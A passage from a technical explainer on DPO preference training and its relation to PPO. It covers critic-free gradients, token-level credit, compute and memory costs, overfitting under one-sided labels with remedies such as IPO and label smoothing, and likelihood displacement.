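Removing the weight therefore removes the reference model as well. Training then raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's with constant force. Rafailov and colleagues tried this as a baseline called unlikelihood, and on Reddit posts the output degenerated. One summary began with "girl" and then repeated "when" over and over. They blame the unconstrained lowering of likelihoods. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, training can always reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely, at the expense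 of the model's general ability to write. They printed only two samples as evidence, because they left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons after seeing the output.

Results from *SimPO* suggest that the fading weight matters more here than the reference model. SimPO uses no reference model but keeps a sigmoid loss, so the weight still shrinks as the margin grows. With proper tuning, training did not collapse. However, SimPO also divides each response's log-probability by its length. Without that division, it produced long, repetitive text, so the fading weight may not be enough by itself.

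### Why no critic is needed

PPO's updates depend on the rewards of a few responses the policy has just generated, and those rewards vary a lot by chance. The critic reduces this noise by providing a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward to expect in that situation.

A DPO step doesn't have this noise, because both responses and the label are in the dataset before training starts, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of a pair's loss exactly. The remaining randomness comes from which pairs are in the batch and from labellers' inconsistent choices, and a critic would reduce neither. A baseline for the prompt would have no effect either, because the loss compares the two responses' implicit rewards, and subtracting the same number from both leaves the margin unchanged.

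GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also works without a critic, makes a similar comparison. It samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. In a group of two with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, the average is 1.25, so the responses get weights of +0.75 and −0.75, which are equal and opposite, as in the DPO gradient. (Standard GRPO also divides these by the group's standard deviation.) Unlike DPO, GRPO needs new responses at every step and a way to score them.

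*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of a critic by comparing PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when batches were small. GRPO caught up at between 256 and 1,024 responses per update on short mathematics problems, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic, and at 2,048 on long tasks in a computer terminal. A larger batch averages away sampling noise, but it can't remove the bias that an inaccurate critic introduces. These results support the view that a critic mainly compensates for sampling noise. DPO is no longer distinctive in lacking a critic, since GRPO lacks one too, but it still differs from both methods because it doesn't sample responses during training.

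Rafailov and colleagues give a further explanation, based on the partition function. One way to approach the best policy $\pi^*$ by sampling is to minimise the KL divergence from $\pi_\theta$ to it. This is the same as maximising the average, over the policy's own responses, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the RLHF objective with $\beta \log Z(x)$ subtracted from the reward. That term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But it acts as a baseline, and without it the gradient estimates can be very noisy.

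They interpret $\beta \log Z(x)$ as the soft value function of the reference model. A value function gives the expected reward from a given starting point, and the soft version gives extra weight to the better responses. In the earlier three-summary example, the reference model's average reward is 0.30 and the best summary's is 1. The soft value is 0.33 when β is 10, 0.55 when β is 1, and 0.93 when β is 0.1.

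With PPO, developers have to estimate this quantity. They can train a critic or, as some earlier teams did, use the reward of a single human-written response to the same prompt as the estimate. DPO's implicit reward already has this baseline subtracted, which is why each implicit reward in the example was 0.55 below the true reward when β was 1.

The soft value corresponds only loosely to PPO's critic. It is one number per prompt and describes the reference model. The critic follows the current policy and makes a new prediction after every token, so it can help identify which part of a response was good or bad.

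### One label for a whole response

A preference label applies to a complete response. If summary A lost because it left out that this was the man's first date, the label doesn't record the reason. In the worked example, the update multiplies the gradient for every token in B by +0.0401 and for every token in A by −0.0401, including tokens that had nothing to do with the labeller's choice.

The loss also depends only on each response's total log-ratio. A's log-ratio of −3 could come from one word that became 20 times less likely, or from 30 tokens that each became about 10% less likely, and the loss would be 0.513 in both cases. This pair therefore doesn't favour the more precise correction, and the policy has to learn from other pairs which words matter. A common word appears about as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones, so the updates to its probability should roughly cancel over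 a large dataset. Invented facts appear mostly in rejected responses, so the updates that make them less likely should add up.

PPO also starts from labels for whole responses, because its reward model trains on the same pairs and scores only the finished text. But the critic can spread that score over the tokens. If the critic's prediction of the final score drops from 1.2 to 0.4 when a summary gives the wrong day, PPO can make that token less likely without penalising everything before it.

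*Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)*, a 2025 blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, presents this as a major weakness of DPO. It argues that DPO needs more data than PPO to learn the same thing, because DPO treats the whole response as a single action and, without a critic, estimates the value of individual tokens with high variance. According to the post, accurate estimates require at least on the order of $m^n$ samples, for a vocabulary of $m$ tokens and responses of length $n$. That figure would make sense for a table that stores every response separately, but a neural network applies what it learns from one response to others. If DPO needed $10^{141}$ samples for 30-token summaries, it would never have worked.

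The post's experiment is more informative. It compares DPO and PPO on LeetCode programming problems, using 1,200 prompts for training and 474 for testing. The training responses came from GPT-4, DeepSeek and other models, and the LeetCode website checked whether each was correct. The SFT model scored 21.2%. As the share of training pairs rose from 20% to 100%, PPO's score climbed steadily from 22.6% to 25.8%. DPO's score peaked at 22.8% with 40% of the data and fell to 19.8% with all of it.

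On 474 problems, chance can move a score by about two points, so DPO's decline may be noise. The six-point gap at the end is less likely to be due to chance. But the critic may not account for all of it, because PPO also trained on its own new responses while DPO trained on text from other models.

The post also describes training on a single pair of solutions to a geometry problem, identical except that one gave the volume of a box as 600 cubic centimetres and the other as 500. The policy had answered correctly before, but at the third step it answered 100. By step 3,100 it was correct again. In the gradient formula, the two responses' gradients cancel exactly up to the first wrong digit, because both have the same tokens in the same context. After that digit, the same words follow different numbers, and the update pushes their probability up in one solution and down in the other. With only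 one pair, the policy has no other examples to show that the number is what matters.

### What the policy can learn about single tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that DPO can assign credit to individual tokens even though its labels don't. They start from the fact that the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. The implicit reward is therefore a sum as well:

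$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \hat r_1 + \hat r_2 + \dots + \hat r_T, \qquad \hat r_t = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

They then repeat the derivation of DPO with each token as a separate action. Let $V^*_t$ be the soft value of the text before token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward for that token. For the best policy, each term in the sum equals

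$$r_t + V^*_{t+1} - V^*_t$$

This is an advantage, the quantity that PPO uses its critic to estimate. Suppose the soft value of an unfinished summary drops from 0.5 to 0.1 after a token that introduces a mistake. If that token has no immediate reward of its own, its implicit reward is −0.4. When the terms are summed over the response, the intermediate values cancel and only the value at the prompt remains. Both responses share that value, so it cancels from the margin, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did. The result is the ordinary DPO loss, and the paper proves that it can represent any token-level reward, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy.

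To see whether a trained policy does this, the team tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a Reddit post about a job offer. A correct summary says the writer was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The team changed the summary to say $250,000 and a management position, then computed the implicit reward of each token. The rewards changed mainly at the two errors and hardly at all elsewhere, even for the words between them. The team describes this as a qualitative result that needs larger studies.

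They also tested beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and continues the most probable ones. If the policy's probabilities contain information about the value of unfinished text, this search should find better summaries. With five beams, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell. Beam search can also help models with no preference training, so the improvement is only indirect evidence of token-level credit.

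The theory and the blog post's criticism can both be right, because the theory describes what the best policy's probabilities contain, while the criticism concerns how much data it takes to reach that policy. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) derives a similar token-level result and notes that the quality of the training data determines how accurate the token rewards are. Some researchers build token-level credit into the training method. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes variants such as token-level DPO, which applies the KL penalty token by token. Others extract the token rewards from a DPO-trained policy and use them for further training, as *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests.

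### Memory and computing time

Dropping the critic and the sampling greatly reduces computation. Li and colleagues estimate that running a token through a network takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. A DPO step therefore takes about eight per token, six for the policy and two for the reference model. Excluding generation, their PPO step takes 16, half of them for the critic. A reward model and a reference model of the same size would add four more.

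Their measurements show how much time and memory it takes to train the critic. When they used an already trained critic without updating it, the median step time fell from 582 to 421 seconds and peak memory fell by 9.4 GB on each GPU. The frozen critic still took up some memory, so these figures don't include everything a critic uses. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) reports a similar memory saving. Standard PPO, with four networks loaded and two of them in training, used 41.4 GB per GPU, while a version with three networks, only one of them in training, used 27.5 GB.

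*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, gives the most direct comparison of PPO and DPO. Using the same prompts, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. PPO's average scores were similar or slightly lower, although the team had not tuned the reward model. For the final models with 8 billion parameters, training PPO's reward model took 9 hours on eight GPUs before reinforcement learning could start, almost as long as the whole of DPO training, which took 10 hours on the same number.

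Generating responses can take up most of a reinforcement learning step. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 81% of the time per step for the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for a larger one. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for continued pre-training, SFT and preference optimisation together. Those models wrote long chains of reasoning, sometimes more than 16,000 tokens, so generation's share would be much smaller for short summaries.

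DPO still takes more compute than SFT on the same prompts, because it processes two responses instead of one and also runs each through the reference model. By the count above, it takes about 2.7 times as much. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 for DPO on a single GPU, a ratio of about three.

Developers can reduce memory use further by caching the reference model's log-probabilities. The reference model and the responses never change, so the software can compute these values once before training, store two numbers per pair, and remove the reference model from memory. For the 271,409 pairs behind the smaller Tülu 3 model, the stored values take up about 2 MB. The Tülu team also ran chosen and rejected responses through the policy separately instead of together, which lowers peak memory use further. Training losses were nearly identical with and without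 the two changes. PPO can't store its reference log-probabilities in advance because it generates its responses during training.

Estimates of the memory saving differ. Lambert says caching cuts peak memory by about 50%. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) lists 77 GB per GPU for DPO and 69 GB for SimPO, a reduction of 10%. The 10% figure fits the memory accounting in the background section, where the reference model takes up 14 of DPO's 140 GB. A 50% saving is plausible only when the policy takes up little more memory than the reference model, for example because the optimiser's data is stored elsewhere.

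SimPO also ran about 20% faster than DPO, close to the 25% expected from counting the operations saved by removing the reference model's pass. Caching the reference model's outputs doesn't give this speed-up in a single pass through the data, because the reference model still has to process every pair once. It saves time when developers make several passes or repeat the training with different settings, since they can reuse the stored outputs.

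## How one-sided labels weaken the pull towards the reference model

A preference pair's weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as its margin grows, but it never reaches zero. If every label on a pair favours the same response, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimises it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that such labels weaken the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO, and concludes that DPO can overfit its dataset however large β is.

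### An infinite reward gap

Suppose labellers prefer summary B of the beach post to summary A every time. The sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry model stays below 1 for any finite reward gap, so matching these labels exactly takes an infinite gap. In the best policy, the odds of A over B are the reference model's odds divided by exp(reward gap / β). With an infinite gap, those odds are zero for any positive β, so the best policy never writes A.

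The KL penalty can't prevent this, because it stays finite even when the policy drops a response entirely. If A and B were the only possible responses and the reference model gave each a probability of one half, a policy that always wrote B would have a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty would be 0.69β, which an infinite reward advantage outweighs for any β.

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which the objective measures preferences. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward difference equals the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. Raising a response's win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. The objective therefore gives a gain of 0.9 percentage points almost six times as much weight as a gain of ten.

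### Why finite data makes one-sided labels common

Few preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look that way. If 80% of labellers prefer B, the probability that three independent labels all favour B is 0.8³ = 0.512. A pair with only one label is always one-sided, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that preference datasets usually have one label per pair, or at most a few.

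The log-ratio gap, $h_\theta$, shows the effect most clearly. It is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, which equals the margin divided by β. With unlimited labels, 80% of them for B, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. At β = 0.1, the gap is then 13.9, which already makes the odds of B over A about a million times higher than in the reference model. With a single label, the gap can grow without limit. That label favours A one time in five, and training then pushes just as hard in the wrong direction.

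The effect of one-sided labels depends on whether the network can fit each pair separately. Suppose there are 100 pairs like this one, with one label each, and 80 of the labels favour the better response. If the pairs are so similar that every update moves all their margins together, the shared margin settles near 1.39, which matches the 80/20 split. If the network can memorise each pair, it can fit all 100 labels, and the margins keep growing, even for the 20 pairs whose labels favour the worse response.

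Fisch and colleagues analyse an extreme form of memorisation, in which no response appears in more than one pair and every response has its own parameter. They prove that minimising the DPO loss then drives every log-ratio gap to infinity, whatever β is. They consider this case more realistic than it sounds, because a policy can have billions of parameters, far more than the number of pairs. But real networks share parameters between responses, so the proof describes a tendency and doesn't predict how large the gaps will become in a given run.

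According to Fisch and colleagues, β can slow the drift but "cannot alter the final destination". However, β still makes a difference if training stops earlier. Once a pair's margin reaches 5, the pair contributes little to further training. That margin corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 50 at β = 0.1 but only 5 at β = 1, so a larger β can keep the policy closer to the reference model.

Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit this kind of overfitting. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse training over a finite number of steps, instead of assuming that it converges, and describe how generalisation worsens as labels become noisier. But training stops for all pairs at once, and Fisch and colleagues found in a simplified word-count model that pairs of similar responses deteriorate faster. Stopping in time for those pairs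 can leave others underfitted.

### How a reward model can protect the policy

A reward model trains on the same labels with the same kind of loss, so a perfect fit would give it infinite reward gaps as well. Azar and colleagues argue that this rarely happens in practice because developers regularise their reward models, which leaves them underfitted. Suppose an underfitted reward model gives B a reward 2 higher than the other response in a one-sided pair. At β = 0.1, the best policy for PPO's objective then has a log-ratio gap of 20. Because the reward gap is finite, the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

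This could explain why PPO sometimes overfits less than DPO even though the two share an optimum in theory. The protection depends on how developers train the reward model, because one that had memorised its labels would give PPO extreme scores. Developers can also stop DPO while its margins are still moderate, but that stops the policy's training too, because the same updates fit the labels and move the policy. In RLHF, they can stop training the reward model early and then optimise the policy for as long as they like. Azar and colleagues base this explanation on common practice, and their experiments don't include a reward model.

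### IPO's finite target

To keep the KL penalty effective, Azar and colleagues replaced the log-odds in the objective with the probability of winning itself. A probability can't exceed 1, so no response can have an infinite advantage. They call the resulting method identity preference optimisation (IPO), because it uses the preference probability unchanged. Like DPO, it trains directly on preference pairs, but with a squared loss:

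$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The target gap comes from counting each label in both directions. Comparing the chosen response with the rejected one gives a target of 1/β, and the reverse comparison gives zero. The squared error is lowest halfway between the two, at 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, the target gap is 5, so the odds of B over A become about 148 times as high as in the reference model. If the gap grows past the target, the loss rises and training narrows the gap again.

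Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on bandit problems with no prompt and only a few possible responses. They started with two responses, one of which always wins, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one half. DPO's best policy always chooses the winner, whatever β is, while IPO's chooses it with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62.2% at β = 1 and 51.2% at β = 10.

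They then trained policies on sampled labels. One dataset had three responses and a single label for each pair, with one response beating both others. The policy had three adjustable numbers, and they trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. DPO ended up always choosing the winning response at every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large.

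If a response had never won a comparison, DPO also drove its probability to zero regardless of β, whereas IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on β. Azar and colleagues expect responses that never win to be much more common in real data. When a small dataset samples from a huge number of possible responses, many appear only once and may never win.

Their last test used four responses. The first beat the second 99% of the time, the second beat the third 75% of the time, and the third beat the first 75% of the time, which makes a cycle. The fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first. The team attributes this difference to the lopsided 99% result, but DPO's choice must also depend on something else, such as an uneven sample of comparisons. When every pair is equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total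 wins, which puts the fourth response on top.

The simpler tests confirm the theory for policies that can fit every pair exactly and are trained for a long time. Azar and colleagues left experiments with language models to future work. A later section covers measurements of how well IPO resists over-optimisation.

### Label smoothing

Another way to get a finite target is to keep DPO's loss but assume that some labels are wrong. Conservative DPO treats each label as flipped with probability ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the method to Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors. With $m$ for the margin, the loss on a pair is

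$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(m) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-m)$$

This is a form of label smoothing, a standard technique in which a classifier trains towards, say, 90% certainty instead of 100%. The pair's weight in the gradient drops from DPO's $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$. It reaches zero when the implied probability of the recorded choice is 1 − ε, which for a 10% flip rate means a margin of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Beyond that point the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin.

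Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *C-3DPO* that IPO also amounts to training with softened labels. Its target margin is always 1/2, which corresponds to an implied preference of 62%. In their view, IPO's soft labels keep the KL penalty effective, and the squared loss isn't necessary for that. The table shows where each loss has its minimum if labellers compare a single pair many times, with β = 0.1.

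| Share of labels for the better response | DPO's log-ratio gap | Conservative DPO's gap (10% flips) | IPO's gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 21.1 | 4.9 |
| 100% | unlimited | 22.0 | 5.0 |

The same β thus has a different effect in each method, and a fair comparison has to tune it separately for each.

The table also shows a drawback of label smoothing. When 80% of labels favour a response, conservative DPO learns a preference of only 74%, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. Chowdhury and colleagues call this a bias and propose robust DPO, a loss that removes it. If the flip rate ε is known, their loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels on average. Its gradient weight is DPO's weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so the weight on a one-sided pair doesn't shrink towards zero. At a flip rate of 10%, it never falls below 0.125.

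Robust DPO did better than DPO in the team's tests, although by the one-sided-label argument alone it should do worse. The team flipped 40% of the labels at random in a set of 10,000 preference pairs, then used the pairs to train a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.82 for IPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO. DPO trained on the clean labels also reached 0.99. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and dialogue data, robust DPO again improved on the SFT model more than DPO did, and conservative DPO improved on it less.

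These are small, older models, and a 40% flip rate is extreme. The film-review runs also made fewer than two passes over the dataset, so the policies had little time to approach an infinite optimum. In such runs, correcting for wrong labels can matter more than limiting the gap.

### Learning the size of the gap

IPO and label smoothing apply the same target to every one-sided pair, whether the chosen response is slightly better or far better. Fisch and colleagues use a reward model to set a separate target for each pair. They train the reward model on the preference data, then fit the policy to its scores:

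$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_1,\,y_2)}\left[\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

If the reward model scores B 1.5 higher, the target margin is 1.5, and the log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 is 15. A reward model's scores are finite, so the targets are too. Apart from a rescaling of β, IPO is the special case in which every chosen response scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0. Training the policy to match the reward model's margins is called reward-model distillation. It brings back the reward model that DPO removed, but that model can score all the responses once before training, so training still doesn't require a critic or text generated by the policy.

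Fisch and colleagues tested the method on the Reddit summarisation task, using a reward model both to relabel the data and to judge the results. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. The judge tended to score longer summaries higher, so training sets that favoured shorter ones were misleading. When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. On those sets, an ensemble of five reward models with different length biases generally gave the best results.

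On dialogue data without this artificial bias, the advantage almost disappeared. The distilled policy beat the SFT model in 65.6% of comparisons, and DPO beat the SFT model in 64.2%. When compared directly, the distilled policy and DPO each won 48.2% of the time. The experiments therefore support distillation mainly as a protection against biased data, which is a different problem from having too few labels per pair. The small difference on ordinary data also fits Lambert's view that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

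Labellers can also record how much better one response is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, require a wider margin when the preference is stronger. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, develop this idea for datasets in which each response has a rating. Their main method, RDPO, uses the loss

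$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta h_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta\right)\right]$$

where Δ is the difference between the two ratings. A smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more influence. If the ratings are equal, the loss is the same as DPO's. If they differ widely, the pair keeps a large weight until its margin has passed the offset.

The offset alone doesn't solve the problem of one-sided labels, because a wider margin still always lowers the loss. A variant called ML-RDPO does solve it by adding a squared penalty to the DPO loss for margins that differ from the rating gap:

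$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma(\beta h_\theta) + \frac{(\Delta - \beta h_\theta)^2}{2V}\right]$$

Here $V$ is the assumed variance of the rating gaps, so a smaller $V$ gives them more influence. With a rating gap of 1 and $V = 1$, the loss for a one-sided pair is lowest at a margin of about 1.23.

Ratings can also greatly reduce the data needed for training. If one response has a reward 5 points higher than another, the worse one is preferred only about once in 150 comparisons. Without ratings, only those rare comparisons distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10. The known error bounds for methods that use only preference labels therefore grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Viano and colleagues prove that their methods avoid this growth if the ratings are accurate, and that some error in the ratings is tolerable.

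They also trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured win rates against the starting models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. On average, RDPO did best and ML-RDPO came second, ahead of DPO, IPO, SimPO and reward-model distillation. RDPO's loss sets no finite target for a one-sided pair, while IPO and distillation do, so in these runs combining labels with ratings seems to have helped more than a finite target did.

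### What a finite gap leaves open

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argue that IPO doesn't fully restore the KL penalty either. Its loss depends only on the ratio between two probabilities, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The same is true of DPO's loss.

In the earlier beach post example, the IPO loss can be zero even when the policy is far from the reference model. The reference model's log-probabilities were −40 for B and −38 for A. With β = 0.1, a policy with log-probabilities of −39 for B and −42 for A has a log-ratio gap of 5, so its loss is zero. A policy with log-probabilities of −60 and −63 has the same gap and also a loss of zero, but it is about 485 million times less likely than the reference model to write B, the better summary.

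Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a unique optimum if the comparisons cover every response that the reference model can produce. Their appendix gives a counterexample with three responses, of which labellers compare only two. IPO then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but leaves the probability of the third undetermined. For language models, almost every possible response is absent from the dataset, and the next section examines what happens to the probabilities of these absent responses.

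Another flaw in IPO is that, when comparisons overlap, an extra label that should increase confidence in a summary can lower its probability. Suppose B beats A and A beats a third summary, C. IPO can meet both targets exactly, which puts B and C two target gaps apart. Fisch and colleagues show that adding a label in which B beats C, which confirms the ranking, reduces that distance to 4/3 of a target gap. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives the three summaries equal probability, IPO's fixed target lowers B's probability from 51% to 45%.

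To control the probabilities themselves, Jiang and colleagues add the SFT loss on the examples used to train the reference model. Their method, maximum preference optimisation, also replaces the log-odds with a bounded preference term and needs no frozen reference model during training. Asadi and colleagues instead penalise changes in the sum of the two responses' log-probabilities. If the sum stays at its reference value, −78 for the beach post, only log-probabilities of −37.5 for B and −40.5 for A give a log-ratio gap of 5, so the chosen summary becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. Adding this constraint to DPO improved results on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational ability, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. But the constraint doesn't directly limit the probabilities of responses outside each pair.

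## How probability moves to responses outside the dataset

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 10. The margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 10) = 0.5 and the loss is about 0.474, down from 0.693 before training. Yet the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely. A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the probability these two responses lost has gone to other responses.

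The same thing happens in real training runs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 pairs of dialogue responses. Between the first pass through the data and the thousandth, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen responses and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. A thousand passes is far more than normal, but the average for the chosen responses had already fallen by 33 by the hundredth. In models that process both images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the chosen responses' implicit reward rose briefly under DPO and then declined steadily.

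In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this phenomenon likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

### Why the chosen response can fall

Each pair's gradient pushes the chosen response's log-probability up, so it is not obvious how that log-probability can fall. The reason is that both responses depend on the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to those parameters. A calculation in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) implies that one small training step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

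$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx c\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $c$ is the learning rate times β times the pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$. The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far a change that makes one response more likely does the same for the other. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 16 and the overlap is 6, the chosen response changes by −2c and the rejected one by −10c. Both fall, and the margin still widens.

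The probability of the chosen response therefore rises only if the overlap is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$. Two summaries of the same post share many words, so the overlap can be large. Other pairs in the batch also overlap with this response, which can raise or lower its probability.

### A response that nobody rated

None of this determines which responses gain the lost probability. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which nearly all of that probability goes to a response that no labeller has seen. The example has three possible responses and a dataset of one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

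| | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (unrated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ a probability of $a$ and $y_2$ a probability of $b$, the loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, regardless of how the policy divides the probability between $y_1$ and $y_3$. PPO's objective rules out the policy in the middle row. The best policy under that objective multiplies each reference probability by a positive factor, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after training.

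Xu and colleagues use this example to complete a proof that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be found by PPO. The second claim depends on the zero in the table, and a language model normally gives every response at least a tiny probability. Suppose the reference model gave $y_3$ a probability of 0.01 and split the rest equally. At β = 0.1, a reward model that scored $y_3$ just 0.61 above $y_1$ would then lead PPO to the same probability of 0.9.

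In this modified example, PPO still has some protection because its KL penalty applies to every response the policy might generate. If the reward model scored $y_1$ and $y_3$ equally, PPO's best policy would write $y_3$ only about 2% of the time. The DPO loss would still be zero for any $y_3$ probability from 2% to 90%, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises from the pair.

In a small simulation, Xu and colleagues showed that the problem can also arise when the reference model gives the unrated response a substantial probability rather than zero. They used eight prompts and eight responses, with one best response per prompt, and trained small networks on a dataset that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of several responses that were missing from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO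 gave them low probabilities and learned the best policy. The simulation can't show how often the problem occurs in language models, where unrated responses resemble rated ones. A later section covers the team's tests on real tasks.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain the gap more generally. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Minimising the loss therefore can't guarantee the protection that the full KL penalty provides.

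The restricted penalty even favours displacement. If $t$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, that response contributes $t \log t$ to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. This quantity is lowest at $t = 1/e$, where it is negative. The KL divergence over all responses can't be negative, so other responses' contributions must offset any negative ones. The restricted penalty leaves out responses outside the dataset, so probability can move to them without adding this offset. Pipano and colleagues prove that, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the restricted objective's best policy gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. This result describes the optimum, and a particular training run may end elsewhere.

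### From "No" to "Yes"

To find out which responses gain probability, Razin and colleagues trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Before DPO, each model had one pass of SFT on the preferred answers. They repeated the experiment for ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

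| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
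| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

The displacement was benign when the two answers were opposites, but when they meant nearly the same thing, much of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. Earlier explanations attributed displacement to the initial SFT, limited model capacity, or interference between many examples or tokens. Interference can't be necessary, because displacement occurred with a single training example and one token per answer. It also occurred in models that had not gone through SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO.

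The proposed explanation concerns how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and multiplies it by each token's vector to get that token's score. Training on a chosen and a rejected token pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Every other token's score then rises or falls depending on how closely its vector matches that difference.

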